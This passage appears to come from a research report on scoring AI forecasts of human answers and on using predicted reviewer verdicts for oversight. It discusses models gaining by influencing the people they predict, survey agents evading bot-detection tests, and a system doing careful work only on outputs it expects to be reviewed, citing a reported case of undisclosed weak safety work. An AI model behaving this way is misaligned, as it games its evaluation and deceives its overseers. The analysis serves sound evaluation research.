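One way to remove the reward for influencing people is to score a model only when nobody has read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose this for an oracle, an AI system that does nothing but answer questions. Their design works as follows:

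1. The oracle gives its answer before anyone can see it.
2. With a small probability, a random event hides the answer permanently. An automatic system waits for the real outcome, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle under a proper scoring rule.
3. Otherwise, the oracle receives no reward and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

The oracle can't increase its reward by influencing readers, because it is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. Its best strategy is to predict what will happen if nobody sees the answer. In the example of the measure, that prediction is 55 percent, not the self-fulfilling 58.3 or the exaggerated 75. The design also suits warnings, because the oracle isn't penalized when people read one and prevent the accident.

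Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the prediction. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network learned only from hidden predictions. Its error on those fell to zero, but its public predictions remained wrong.

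The lasting error in public forecasts is one drawback of the method. If an official wants to know how many people will support the measure after the forecast appears, the correct answer is 57 percent, but the oracle's forecast is 55 percent. Researchers could estimate the difference by showing the forecast to a random half of a survey sample, but they would need about 9,700 people in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point effect.

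Another drawback is that only forecasts hidden from users count toward the score. If developers hide one forecast in 20, they need 2,000 questions to get 100 scored forecasts. A one-time test with locked predictions avoids this problem.

The method also depends on automatic scoring. If a person reads a hidden answer to grade it, the oracle could raise its score by influencing that person. With a survey, everyone involved would have to be kept from knowing the forecast until the results were in. The method can't handle questions about a policy that officials will adopt only if the forecast is favorable, unless they sometimes adopt it without seeing the forecast.

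The protection also fails if people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the first oracle may predict this, and its answer will then describe a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer.

### When millions already use the model

A popular chatbot creates a similar problem on a much larger scale. Evaluators can hide its forecast about a measure, but many of the people they are about to survey may already have discussed the measure with the same model. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, as Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) note. Hiding the forecast prevents respondents from reacting to it, but the model may still have influenced their answers through these earlier conversations.

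A model that changes the answers it predicts can score better without knowing more. Suppose a model presents a policy favorably and overestimates its popularity, forecasting 65 percent support when the true figure is 60. If its conversations with users raise support to 63 percent, its error falls from 5 points to 2. Hiding the forecast would not prevent this, because the conversations changed the answers.

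The effect on political opinions is probably small at present. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5 percent of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting, and about 5.75 percent touched on politics or social issues. Even if one adult in 20 had a conversation as persuasive as the open one in their experiment, and all these conversations favored the same position, national support for it would rise by only about 1 point, less than the typical sampling error in a survey of 1,000 people. But unlike sampling errors, which largely cancel out over many questions, a consistent push toward the model's views would remain.

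The influence on language may be broader, because it doesn't depend on the subject. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people draft or refine text with AI, which favors particular words, tones and rhetorical patterns. Earlier studies summarized in *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) found that people write more positive reviews with a positively biased assistant, and that the choice of assistant affects how similar their essays are. A model could therefore get better at predicting the wording of reviews or comments because people have started to write more like it, even if no survey respondents paste in AI answers.

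Testing a model before its release may not avoid this problem, because the model may share many opinions and habits of style with its developer's earlier models, which the public has already used. Comparing users with nonusers is also unreliable, since the two groups probably differ in age, education and interests.

A randomized trial would be better, but it would need a different control group from the one in Velez and colleagues' experiment. Their control group used an unmodified chatbot, so the experiment measured the effect of the secret instructions, not any influence the chatbot already had. To measure that influence, researchers could pay a random group of users to give up chatbots for two months and then survey both groups. Even this would capture only the effect of recent conversations, because the people who gave up chatbots would have used them before and would still read what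 others write with AI.

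## What happens when the people change?

Even a forecast that nobody has seen can become wrong, because the people whose answers it is scored against change. Population drift is a change over time in who answers or how they answer that the forecast did not cause. People change their opinions, different people join the pool of respondents, regular respondents become practiced at surveys, and AI writes some of the answers. Evaluators need to separate these causes because the remedies differ. A new survey gives the right answer key if opinions have changed, but not if AI wrote many of the survey's answers.

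### How drift corrupts a score

Suppose adults split 60/40 on a new tax in 2024, and a model forecasts exactly that. If they split 50/50 by 2026, the same forecast is off by 0.10 in total variation distance. That is more than half the best model's average distance on SimBench, 0.191. In a dataset where a uniform forecast is typically off by 0.34, about the SimBench average, an extra error of 0.10 lowers a model's score by 29 points out of 100. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet led the largest Llama model by 12 points.

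Keeping the old key causes a different problem once newer models take the test:

| Forecast | Error against the 2024 answers | Error against the 2026 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Older model: 60/40 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Newer model: 50/50 | 0.10 | 0 |

An evaluator who still used the 2024 answers would conclude that the newer model was worse at predicting people, even though its information about them was more recent.

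Stating the date in the question solves part of the problem. SimBench's prompts give the year for several large surveys, including the European Social Survey and Afrobarometer. But for its US opinion polls, the prompt includes only "You are from the United States", so a model that forecasts current opinion could lose points if opinion has changed since the poll. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their static data can't test how well models predict shifts in opinion.

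### Opinions move at different speeds

In Gallup's polls, support for legal recognition of same-sex marriage rose from 27 percent of Americans in 1996 to 71 percent in 2023, an average of 1.6 points a year. At that rate, an answer key would be off by 10 points after about six years. Opinion on abortion has moved much more slowly. Gallup asks whether abortion should be legal under any circumstances, only under certain circumstances, or not at all. Between 1975 and 2023, the distribution of answers shifted by 13 points in total, or less than 0.3 points a year.

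Views of the economy can change within months. The finance chiefs Graham and colleagues surveyed rated the US economy out of 100, and their average rating had a standard deviation of 6.7 points from quarter to quarter. An answer key from one quarter could therefore be badly out of date a year later.

People's later answers can be hard to predict even when you know their earlier ones. In Ziems and colleagues' life-changes task, the final wave of the survey came eight years after the one before, and the best model was only 65 percent accurate.

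The political scientist Kevin Munger calls the underlying problem temporal validity. It is a form of external validity, which is the extent to which a finding holds outside the setting of the original study. Munger's *Temporal Validity* defines it as the form in which the other setting is in the future, as it always is when someone applies a finding. His *Knowledge Decays* (2019) argues that knowledge decay can be a large source of error when the subject changes quickly.

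One of Munger's examples in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* is a 2020 experiment that gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one. Instagram moved to a much more heavily algorithmic feed in the summer of 2021, before the results came out in 2023. Munger calls the study "already historical" because nobody can repeat it on the platforms as they were.

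Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024) question some premises of this argument in *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*. As they describe it, Munger holds that prediction to new settings is generally impossible for researchers who take an "agnostic" approach, which avoids assumptions the data can't support. They reply that researchers can, and sometimes must, use background knowledge where the data fall short.

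This seems right for answer keys. A 2024 survey can't by itself show that its results still hold in 2026, but opinion on abortion has changed slowly for nearly fifty years, which is a good reason to trust a two-year-old key on it. A new subject has no such history. If evaluators can still reach the same population, they can also ask the same question again, which was impossible in the Instagram case.

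### The pool of respondents changes

Researchers can no longer check a result by recruiting a new sample from Mechanical Turk. The marketplace opened in late 2005 and at one time had more than 500,000 registered workers, according to Kauffman's *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026). It closed permanently on September 30, 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, 2026). At least 1,614 of the 7,167 questions in SimBench's broad-population part, or 23 percent, involve predicting its workers' answers. The data for these questions come from studies published between 2016 and 2021 and still show what those workers chose at the time.

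The pool had also changed before it closed. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* reviews early research that found the workers were demographically diverse but leaned liberal and included very few older adults. Later, the psychologist Leib Litman found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker accounts. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that Litman concluded many apparent bots were people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the money. A sample labeled "US workers" may therefore have included people who had never lived in the United States.

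A pool can also change almost overnight. In July 2021, a teenager's TikTok video about earning money on Prolific, another site where researchers recruit participants, brought in tens of thousands of new users, mostly young women. An influx like this can change a survey's result even if nobody changes their mind. If 70 percent of younger people and 40 percent of older people support a policy, a sample with equal numbers of each will show 55 percent support. If younger people become 70 percent of the sample, support rises to 61 percent.

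Practice changes the answers of people who stay. Jesse Chandler and colleagues had participants complete the same 12 experimental tasks twice, a few days to a month apart, and reported in 2015 that the effects were markedly smaller the second time. Practice is especially likely to change how people play games. Someone who has played the two-thirds-of-the-average game and seen how low the winning number was will probably pick a lower number next time. A model that correctly predicts how newcomers play would then seem to underestimate how strategically people think.

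Experience with AI may have similar effects on people who answer without using it. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) suggests that participants may cooperate or trust less if they suspect their partner in a game is a language model. Their choices are still human responses, but may differ from those of people who played the same game in 2015.

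### How many answers does AI write?

Researchers have reported widespread use of AI by crowd workers since 2023, when Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33 to 46 percent of Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model for a summarizing task, though their experiment involved only 44 workers. In a later study cited by Rilla and colleagues, up to 24 percent of crowd workers used a language model even when asked not to. Rilla and colleagues also ran a pilot study on Prolific, where 45 percent of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. One response included the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

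These figures cover written answers, and copying or pasting doesn't prove that someone used AI. They probably overstate the problem for multiple-choice questions like SimBench's, because choosing an option takes less effort than consulting a chatbot. AI agents that complete the whole survey are a greater threat to the data from such questions.

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) showed that such an agent can give convincing answers. The agent, built on OpenAI's o4-mini, receives a persona with an age, education, income and home state, and remembers its earlier answers. It pauses as if reading, moves the mouse and types one key at a time, with typos. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 attention checks, questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. It named 30 percent of state capitals correctly when its persona had not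 finished high school, compared with 95.5 percent when its persona had a postgraduate degree.

We can't tell how many agents are taking surveys just from knowing that an agent can do this. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept five tests that many agents failed and almost no people did. One looks for typing that is unnaturally fast or regular. Another hides instructions in transparent text that software can read but people can't see. A third, called a reverse shibboleth, checks for knowledge or skill that AI has and most people lack. The researchers then ran the survey on seven platforms and counted every participant who failed at least one of the five tests.

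| Source of respondents | Number of respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

Some who failed the tests may have been people who pasted text or looked up answers. The tests may also miss people who use AI for only part of a survey.

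A study funded by Prolific found much less AI use. It flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16 percent of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The researchers attributed most of the flagged responses to older scripted bots, because they were of poor quality, while real chatbots did better than people on nearly all the quality measures. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports Westwood's objections that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders can't test its detection tool. The study recruited people with high approval ratings, who may be more reliable than the average respondent. Both studies still found that Mechanical Turk was by far the worst source.

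Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that completing one survey is much easier than keeping a false identity on a platform that tracks devices and behavior over time. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is important. Surveys with a public link don't have this tracking. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes one that had 32 responses after three weeks and 2,334 after the fourth. The researchers suspected that AI had generated most of them.

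Zhang and colleagues also commissioned an agent from a designer who knew their tests in advance. It passed every test it attempted, but each survey took it 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run, while participants earned $1. Nobody could profit from the agent at those prices, but the cost is less likely to deter someone who wants to change a survey's result. Adding 100 false responses would cost about $620 and require getting 100 accounts past the platform's checks.

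### Why AI-written answers are the worst case

If opinions or the pool of respondents change, the answer key still records what some group of people said. But when AI writes some of the answers, evaluators are partly grading the model against other models, which may make the same mistakes.

Suppose that 60 percent of people support a measure, but AI systems asked to play survey respondents support it 75 percent of the time. One model correctly forecasts 60 percent, and another shares the AI respondents' bias and forecasts 75. As the share of AI-written answers grows, the gap between their scores shrinks:

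| Share of answers written by AI | Support in the survey | Error of the correct forecast | Error of the biased forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0 points | 15 points |
| 6% | 60.9% | 0.9 | 14.1 |
| 20% | 63% | 3 | 12 |
| 41% | 66.2% | 6.2 | 8.8 |
| 50% | 67.5% | 7.5 | 7.5 |

If AI writes more than half of the answers, the biased model scores higher. Doubling the number of respondents reduces sampling error but not the error from AI-written answers, and a noise ceiling estimated from the same answers would not reveal it. Locking the forecasts in advance doesn't help either, since AI respondents can still take the survey afterwards.

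The bias in this example is hypothetical, but models do share some tendencies. Westwood's agent never endorsed two statements in a questionnaire about the desire for chaos, probably because of its safety training. The models that Hu and colleagues tested had trouble predicting answers about manipulation and conspiracy beliefs, perhaps for the same reason. A contaminated survey would therefore tend to hide a model's errors on the subjects where it predicts people least accurately. AI-written answers also tend to vary less than human ones, as Rilla and colleagues note, which would favor models that underestimate how much people differ.

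Some evidence suggests that contamination changes real results. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 in person. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed a detection test, the averages were 1.22 and 0.85, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. A model that correctly predicted the original Mechanical Turk average would have been badly wrong about what the human respondents thought.

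### What the remedies cost

Each cause of drift calls for a different check and remedy:

| Cause | How to check for it | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions move | Repeat the question with a new sample recruited the same way | Replace the key | A new survey |
| The pool changes | Compare respondents' age, education and so on with the previous wave | Reweight the answers | Less precision |
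| Respondents become practiced | Compare newcomers with regulars in the same wave | Limit how often people take part | Slower recruitment |
| AI writes answers | Compare the results with a verified sample | Screen respondents or question them in person | Staff time and loss of privacy |

Evaluators can check whether answers have changed by asking new people some of the same questions in every wave. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change from 50 to 55 percent in the share giving a particular answer, at the usual 5 percent significance level, they need about 1,560 people per wave. They need only about 390 to detect a change from 50 to 60 percent. Zhang and colleagues paid $1 per person for a short survey. At that rate, 1,560 people would cost $1,560 before platform fees, and each person could answer several questions. But if evaluators test many questions, about one in 20 of those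 whose answers haven't changed will appear to show a change.

Repeated items also make it possible to compare scores from different years. Suppose that last year's model had an average distance of 0.12, and that this year's model also gets 0.12, on this year's questions. To find out whether there has been progress, evaluators can test the old model again, in exactly the same version:

1. On the repeated items, with new answers from people, the old model's error rises from 0.12 to 0.15. Its forecasts and the wording are the same, so the increase of 0.03 comes from changes in the answers.
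2. On this year's new items, its error is 0.16. If the repeated items are otherwise typical, the new ones are about 0.01 harder.
3. The new model's error on those new items is 0.12, so it is better than the old one by 0.04.

A newer model may predict people's answers better than an older one only because its training data are more recent. Evaluators can check this by comparing the two models on repeated items where people's answers barely changed. They also need to keep the repeated items and the answers private, or later models may learn them, but this makes it harder for outsiders to check the scores. A commercial model may no longer be available a year later, so evaluators should include at least one model whose weights they can store among those they retest.

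**Reweighting.** If the share of younger people in the sample has grown from 50 to 70 percent, evaluators can give each of their answers a weight of 0.71 and each older person's a weight of 1.67. This restores the original balance and brings measured support in the earlier example back from 61 to 55 percent. The estimate is less precise, however, because it depends more on the answers of fewer older people. In this case, 1,000 weighted answers are about as informative as 840 from a balanced sample.

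Reweighting corrects only for characteristics that evaluators have measured. It can't remove AI agents that claim to be 70 years old, or correct for differences between people who answer surveys and people of the same age who don't. The second problem could be serious, because roughly 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts, according to Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* Verasight sells surveys, so it has an interest in how people view other methods.

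According to Rilla and colleagues, live sessions in which people answer aloud offer the strongest verification but require much more staff time. Recording video raises privacy concerns, and tighter controls may make participants more suspicious that AI is involved, which could change their behavior. A cheaper approach is to use a verified sample of a few hundred people to check a large online survey. The two samples must come from similar populations, or evaluators could mistake an ordinary difference, such as one between students and retirees, for AI contamination.

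Detection tests cost less but can stop working once designers know about them. Agents working alone failed the tests every time if their designers didn't know them, but the agent built with full knowledge of the tests evaded them. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend changing the tests regularly and trying each new one on verified people. Three of their 12 original tests were so hard that more than 16 percent of real people failed.

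Evaluators can decide in advance when a key becomes too old to use. If they can tolerate an error of 3 points, the average rates of change in the Gallup polls suggest replacing a key on same-sex marriage after less than two years and one on abortion after about 11. These are rough guides because opinion doesn't change at a constant rate. A war, a scandal or a court ruling can make a key obsolete within weeks, so evaluators should also repeat the survey after major events. For questions with no earlier polling to show a trend, a one-year limit would be a cautious starting point.

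### Choosing the reference population

All these remedies assume that evaluators have decided whose answers they want to track. An answer key from one country or platform is an anchor, a trusted standard for checking a model, only for that group. In Ziems and colleagues' opinion tests, the lowest average error for any model was 0.23 for India and 0.48 for Myanmar, so a good result in one country is weak evidence of a good result in the other. *Beyond WEIRD*, a study of simulated respondents, notes that earlier research had mostly not tested whether such respondents reflect the views of people outside Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries.

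Combining many groups makes a test broader, but the average score describes no particular population. About 28 percent of SimBench's data comes from the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Its respondents include nationally representative samples, visitors to a joke website and volunteers who took a personality test for fun. Hu and colleagues also give models the official English version of every question, although many respondents answered in another language. Any difference in meaning between the English version and the one respondents read would count as the model's error.

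The right reference population depends on what the score is for. Evaluators who want to know whether a model can advise a US health department should survey US adults, including those who rarely go online. To measure progress over several years, evaluators may do better with a narrower group they can reach the same way each time, such as registered voters drawn at random from an official list. Such a list doesn't depend on a company keeping its website open, though the people on it will still change.

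## Can predicted human verdicts replace real ones in oversight?

An AI system can write 10,000 replies to customers in a day, far more than a company's staff could read. The company can supervise it by having a second model predict whether a human reviewer would approve each reply, while reviewers check a random sample. Each prediction is a human-response task because the reviewer's verdict counts as the correct answer, even if the reviewer is wrong about the reply.

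The company could use the predictions to estimate what share of the replies its reviewers would approve, or to decide which replies to send. It can use the random sample to correct the estimated share even if the predictions are biased, but not to correct decisions about individual replies, because it never learns what a reviewer would have said about most of them.

### Predicting considered judgments from quick ones

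A reviewer who spends an hour checking sources will catch errors that a quick reading misses, but hour-long reviews are too expensive to collect in large numbers. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller et al., 2018) tested whether algorithms could learn to predict slow judgments from many quick ones and a few slow ones.

The researchers gave volunteers two tasks. In one, volunteers estimated whether one quantity was smaller than another, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They stated a probability within 15 seconds, could revise it during the next minute, and could revise it again during the three minutes after that. In the other, they had up to eight minutes to judge whether a political statement was true, and could search the web. The researchers collected about 26,500 judgments on 2,379 estimation questions and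 1,769 statements.

The algorithms had to predict the final probability that a particular person gave. The table shows their mean squared errors, where lower is better.

| Prediction | Political statements | Estimation questions |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50 percent | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Best algorithm, trained on all the slow judgments | 0.123 | 0.098 |
| Best algorithm, trained on about 3 percent of them | 0.127 | 0.112 |
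| The true answer, with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.216 |

Predicting the true answer with full confidence did much worse than always predicting 50 percent, because people were often unsure or wrong. Removing most of the slow judgments from the training data did little harm, but people's quick and slow judgments were more alike than the researchers had hoped, so the quick ones were an unusually good substitute.

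When all the slow judgments were available, the best algorithm ignored the wording of the question and the identity of the person. It relied on other people's judgments of the same question, so it could not have predicted a verdict on something nobody had reviewed. Evans and colleagues also tried language models, but these overfitted the small dataset, and the researchers concluded that their data were unlikely to be a good test of the idea.

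Current language models can read a new reply and the reviewers' guidelines, so that obstacle is probably much smaller now. Ought ran the project with the Oxford researchers, and its page *Predicting Slow Judgments* connects the work to distillation, a proposal for overseeing AI. Developers would train fast models to predict human judgments, including those people reach with AI's help.

### How a small sample corrects many predictions

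Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that corrects many model predictions with a small random sample of real human answers. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for fields such as astronomy and ecology, building on older techniques from survey sampling. To estimate an approval rate, analysts would proceed as follows:

1. Reviewers judge n outputs drawn at random.
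2. The model predicts the verdicts on those outputs without seeing the real ones. It also predicts the verdicts on N outputs that nobody has reviewed.
3. Analysts calculate the predicted approval rate for the N unreviewed outputs.
4. On the n reviewed outputs, they subtract the real approval rate from the predicted one. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this difference the rectifier.
5. They subtract the rectifier from the rate in step 3.

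Suppose the company draws 400 of 10,400 replies for review. The model predicts that reviewers would approve 80 percent of the other 10,000. On the 400, it predicts 81 percent approval, but reviewers approve 74 percent. The model overestimates approval by 7 points, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 80 − 7 = 73 percent.

The standard error of this estimate is

√(variance of (prediction − verdict) / n + variance of predictions / N)

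If the model and the reviewers disagree on 15 percent of the 400 replies, the first variance is 0.15 − 0.07² = 0.1451. The second is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. The standard error is √(0.1451/400 + 0.16/10,000), or 1.95 percentage points, and the 95 percent confidence interval is 73 percent plus or minus 3.8 points. The reviewers' verdicts alone would give 74 percent plus or minus 4.3 points. Without the model, the company would need about 508 human checks for the same precision, so the 10,000 predictions replace about 108 of them.

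Analysts can get a more precise estimate by giving the predictions less weight. *PPI++* (2023) multiplies them by a factor, λ, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. Setting λ to 0 ignores the model, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. Here the best value is about 0.63. The estimate becomes 74 + 0.63 × (80 − 81), or 73.4 percent, and the 400 checks give the same precision as about 596 would without the predictions. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that for yes-or-no verdicts this tuned version reaches the theoretical limit of precision in large samples, so a more sophisticated formula would gain little more from the same predictions.

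Correcting the average leaves every individual prediction as it was. The figures in the example imply the following counts:

| | Reviewers approve | Reviewers reject |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicts approval | 280 | 44 |
| Model predicts rejection | 16 | 60 |

If the company had sent every reply that the model predicted reviewers would approve, reviewers would have rejected about 14 percent of those replies (44 of 324). An accurate estimate of the approval rate would not prevent these errors.

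### Why the human sample can shrink but not vanish

The predictions become more valuable as the model and the reviewers agree more. In the table, the reviewers' approval rate stays at 74 percent, and the ratio of wrong approvals to wrong rejections stays the same.

| Disagreement | Value of 400 checks, original method | Value of 400 checks, tuned method |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 319 | 427 |
| 15% | 508 | 596 |
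| 10% | 735 | 820 |
| 5% | 1,360 | 1,450 |
| 1% | 4,380 | 4,550 |

At 25 percent disagreement, the original method gives less precise estimates than ignoring the model would, because the predictions add more noise than information. Tuning avoids this.

The company could also review fewer replies and keep the precision of 400 unaided checks. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for how many fewer: the required human sample shrinks by a fraction of about R², the share of the variation in verdicts that the predictions explain. In the example R² is 0.34, so about 265 checks would be enough. At 1 percent disagreement R² is 0.95, and about 21 checks would seem to be enough.

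But 21 checks cannot establish that the disagreement rate is as low as 1 percent. At that rate, reviewers would probably find no disagreements, but they would also have a 5 percent chance of finding none if the true rate were 13 percent. Small samples also make the usual statistical tests unreliable. In simulations, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) found in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that the standard test for prediction-powered inference could produce too many false positives when the human sample was small. They suggest a permutation test, which avoids the normal approximation but has less power. Without any human checks, the company cannot calculate the rectifier and has only the model's figure of 80 percent.

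Predicted verdicts can also replace only a limited share of human checks when the system under review is very good. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that even an unlimited number of verdicts from a judge no more accurate than the evaluated model can reduce the number of human checks needed by at most half. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the reduction is at most three quarters.

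In the example, the predictor agrees with reviewers on 85 percent of replies and reviewers approve 74 percent, so the limit of two does not apply. If the system improves until reviewers approve 95 percent, the limit will apply unless the predictor agrees with them on more than 95 percent. When Dorner and colleagues tested models on exam questions and chatbot comparisons, the possible gain almost always stayed below a factor of two. The clearest exception was when leading models judged a much weaker one.

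### Mixing people and simulated participants

Social scientists use the same method to make experiments cheaper. In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) combine human participants' answers with model predictions of how other people would respond. They treat the human answers as the standard and measure the benefit of the predictions by the effective sample size, the number of participants needed to get an equally precise result without predictions.

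Adding predicted responses to human ones has produced only small gains on real data. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) report in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that adding 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas raised the effective sample size to 11,275 at most. That gain implies a correlation of only about 0.35 between the predicted and human decisions. Another study they cite used 100 human responses from each of two large surveys, and the gain was at most 14 percent.

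More accurate models should increase these gains, but people's inconsistency limits how accurate any model can be. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether someone with enough human data to estimate the model's bias reliably would be just as happy using those data alone.

Treating the predictions as real answers would be cheaper but can be badly misleading. Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation by Egami and others in which the predicted labels were 90 percent accurate. When the researchers used these labels in a regression without correcting them, the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time. The errors were spread unevenly, so they distorted the relationship the regression was meant to measure.

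van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, extend the method to randomized experiments, in which some participants respond and a model predicts the outcomes for everyone. A company could use such a design to test whether a new set of instructions raises its system's approval rate. The guide to their software, *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026), includes an example with a budget of $5,000, in which a human response costs $5 and a prediction costs 1 cent:

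| Design | People | Simulated participants | Expected standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 1,000 | 0 | 0.0595 |
| Best mixture | 970 | 7,500 | 0.0431 |

The mixture is about as precise as an experiment with 1,900 people. However, van Loon and Kanopka created the data for this example by adding noise to the true outcomes, so the predictions correlated with those outcomes at about 0.77 and 0.64. Even with predictions this good, 97 percent of the budget goes to people in the best design. The moral-dilemma study suggests that real predictions can be much less informative.

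### How far AI judges agree with people

Developers already use language models in place of human raters to judge other models' output. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) was an early proposal to have a model choose the better of two answers or score a single answer. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) reports that GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators more than 80 percent of the time in that study, about as often as two people agreed with each other. Finer scales may add little, because in another study the same paper describes, GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10 but its scores distinguished only three levels of quality when compared with human scores.

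A high agreement rate does not guarantee that a judge scores models accurately or identifies bad outputs. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 85 percent agreement can still overstate or understate a model's true score by up to 15 points. Because the error can differ between models, two models may have to be more than 30 points apart before their ranking is certain. Agreement can also be high just because most outputs are good. If reviewers approve 90 percent of outputs, a judge that approves everything agrees with them 90 percent of the time but does not identify any of the bad ones.

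The way evaluators set up a judge can also affect its verdicts. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a judge that accepts or rejects answers, varying only the example verdicts in its prompt. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 percentage points above the human consensus on one dataset and 19.5 on another. An equally strong skew toward rejection had no such effect. Balancing the examples removed the inflation, but the judge remained unreliable on individual answers.

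Evaluators can try to remove a known bias from an LLM judge, such as a preference for longer answers, but people may share the preference. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that people gave higher scores to the longer summaries in a collection of machine-written ones. Correcting for length reduced the method's success at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) instead adjusts a judge's confidence for many groups of answers at once, such as those from models in the judge's own family. In its tests, this also reduced biases that nobody had specified in advance.

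Evaluators can use prediction-powered inference without knowing what the biases are. Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested it on six datasets of machine translations with complete human scores. They gave the method between 20 and 200 of the human scores, along with automatic scores for 800 other passages, and checked its estimates against the full data. With one AI judge, uncorrected 95 percent intervals contained the true difference between two translation systems only about 30 percent of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95 percent of the time and were still narrower than intervals based on the human scores alone. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to ranked results and tests it on a public benchmark and a product in use.

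Evaluators need to estimate the correction separately for each system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction may not hold equally well across models. Suppose reviewers would approve 73 percent of replies from both a company's old system and its new one. The predictor overestimates approval by 7 points for the old system but by 15 for the new one, perhaps because the new replies are longer, so it predicts 88 percent approval for the new system. If the company applies the old 7-point correction, it gets 81 percent and wrongly concludes that the new system is 8 points better.

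### What the random sample must be like

If an AI system can tell which outputs people will check, it could do careful work on those and worse work on the rest. Suppose reviewers would approve 74 percent of the checked replies but only 60 percent of the unchecked ones. The corrected estimate would still be about 73 percent, and the confidence interval would not reveal the problem. This concern is realistic because OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. The company should choose the sample only after the system has finished its work, using random numbers that the system cannot access.

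Reviewers can check suspicious replies more often than others, as long as they record each reply's chance of being reviewed and weight the results accordingly. A reply that had a 1 in 10 chance of review counts as 10 replies. But if reviewers check only the replies that customers complain about, they can't estimate how good the others are, however they weight the results.

Analysts must correct the predictor using verdicts it was not trained on. If developers train it on the 400 verdicts and then measure its errors on the same 400, it will look more accurate than it is on the other 10,000, and the correction will usually be too small. They can avoid this by training on one half of the 400 and measuring errors on the other, then swapping the halves.

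The checked outputs also have to come from the same population as the unchecked ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes an alternative correction for cases where they don't, and finds that it remains unbiased under an assumption about the judge that the paper describes as mild. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise in large samples than an older correction, which estimates separately how often a judge misclassifies good and bad outputs. Their proof applies when the checked outputs are a random sample.

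The choice of reviewers matters as much as the choice of outputs to review. If the company wants to know which medical replies doctors would approve but has crowd workers do the checks, the corrections will move the predictions toward the crowd workers' verdicts instead of the doctors'. The checks also have to be recent, since reviewers' standards can change over time. Keeping the same experts can be difficult. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of AI on executive decisions, notes that an organization gradually loses access to the experts who took part, which makes it harder to add newer models to the test.

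### How a good average can hide a disaster

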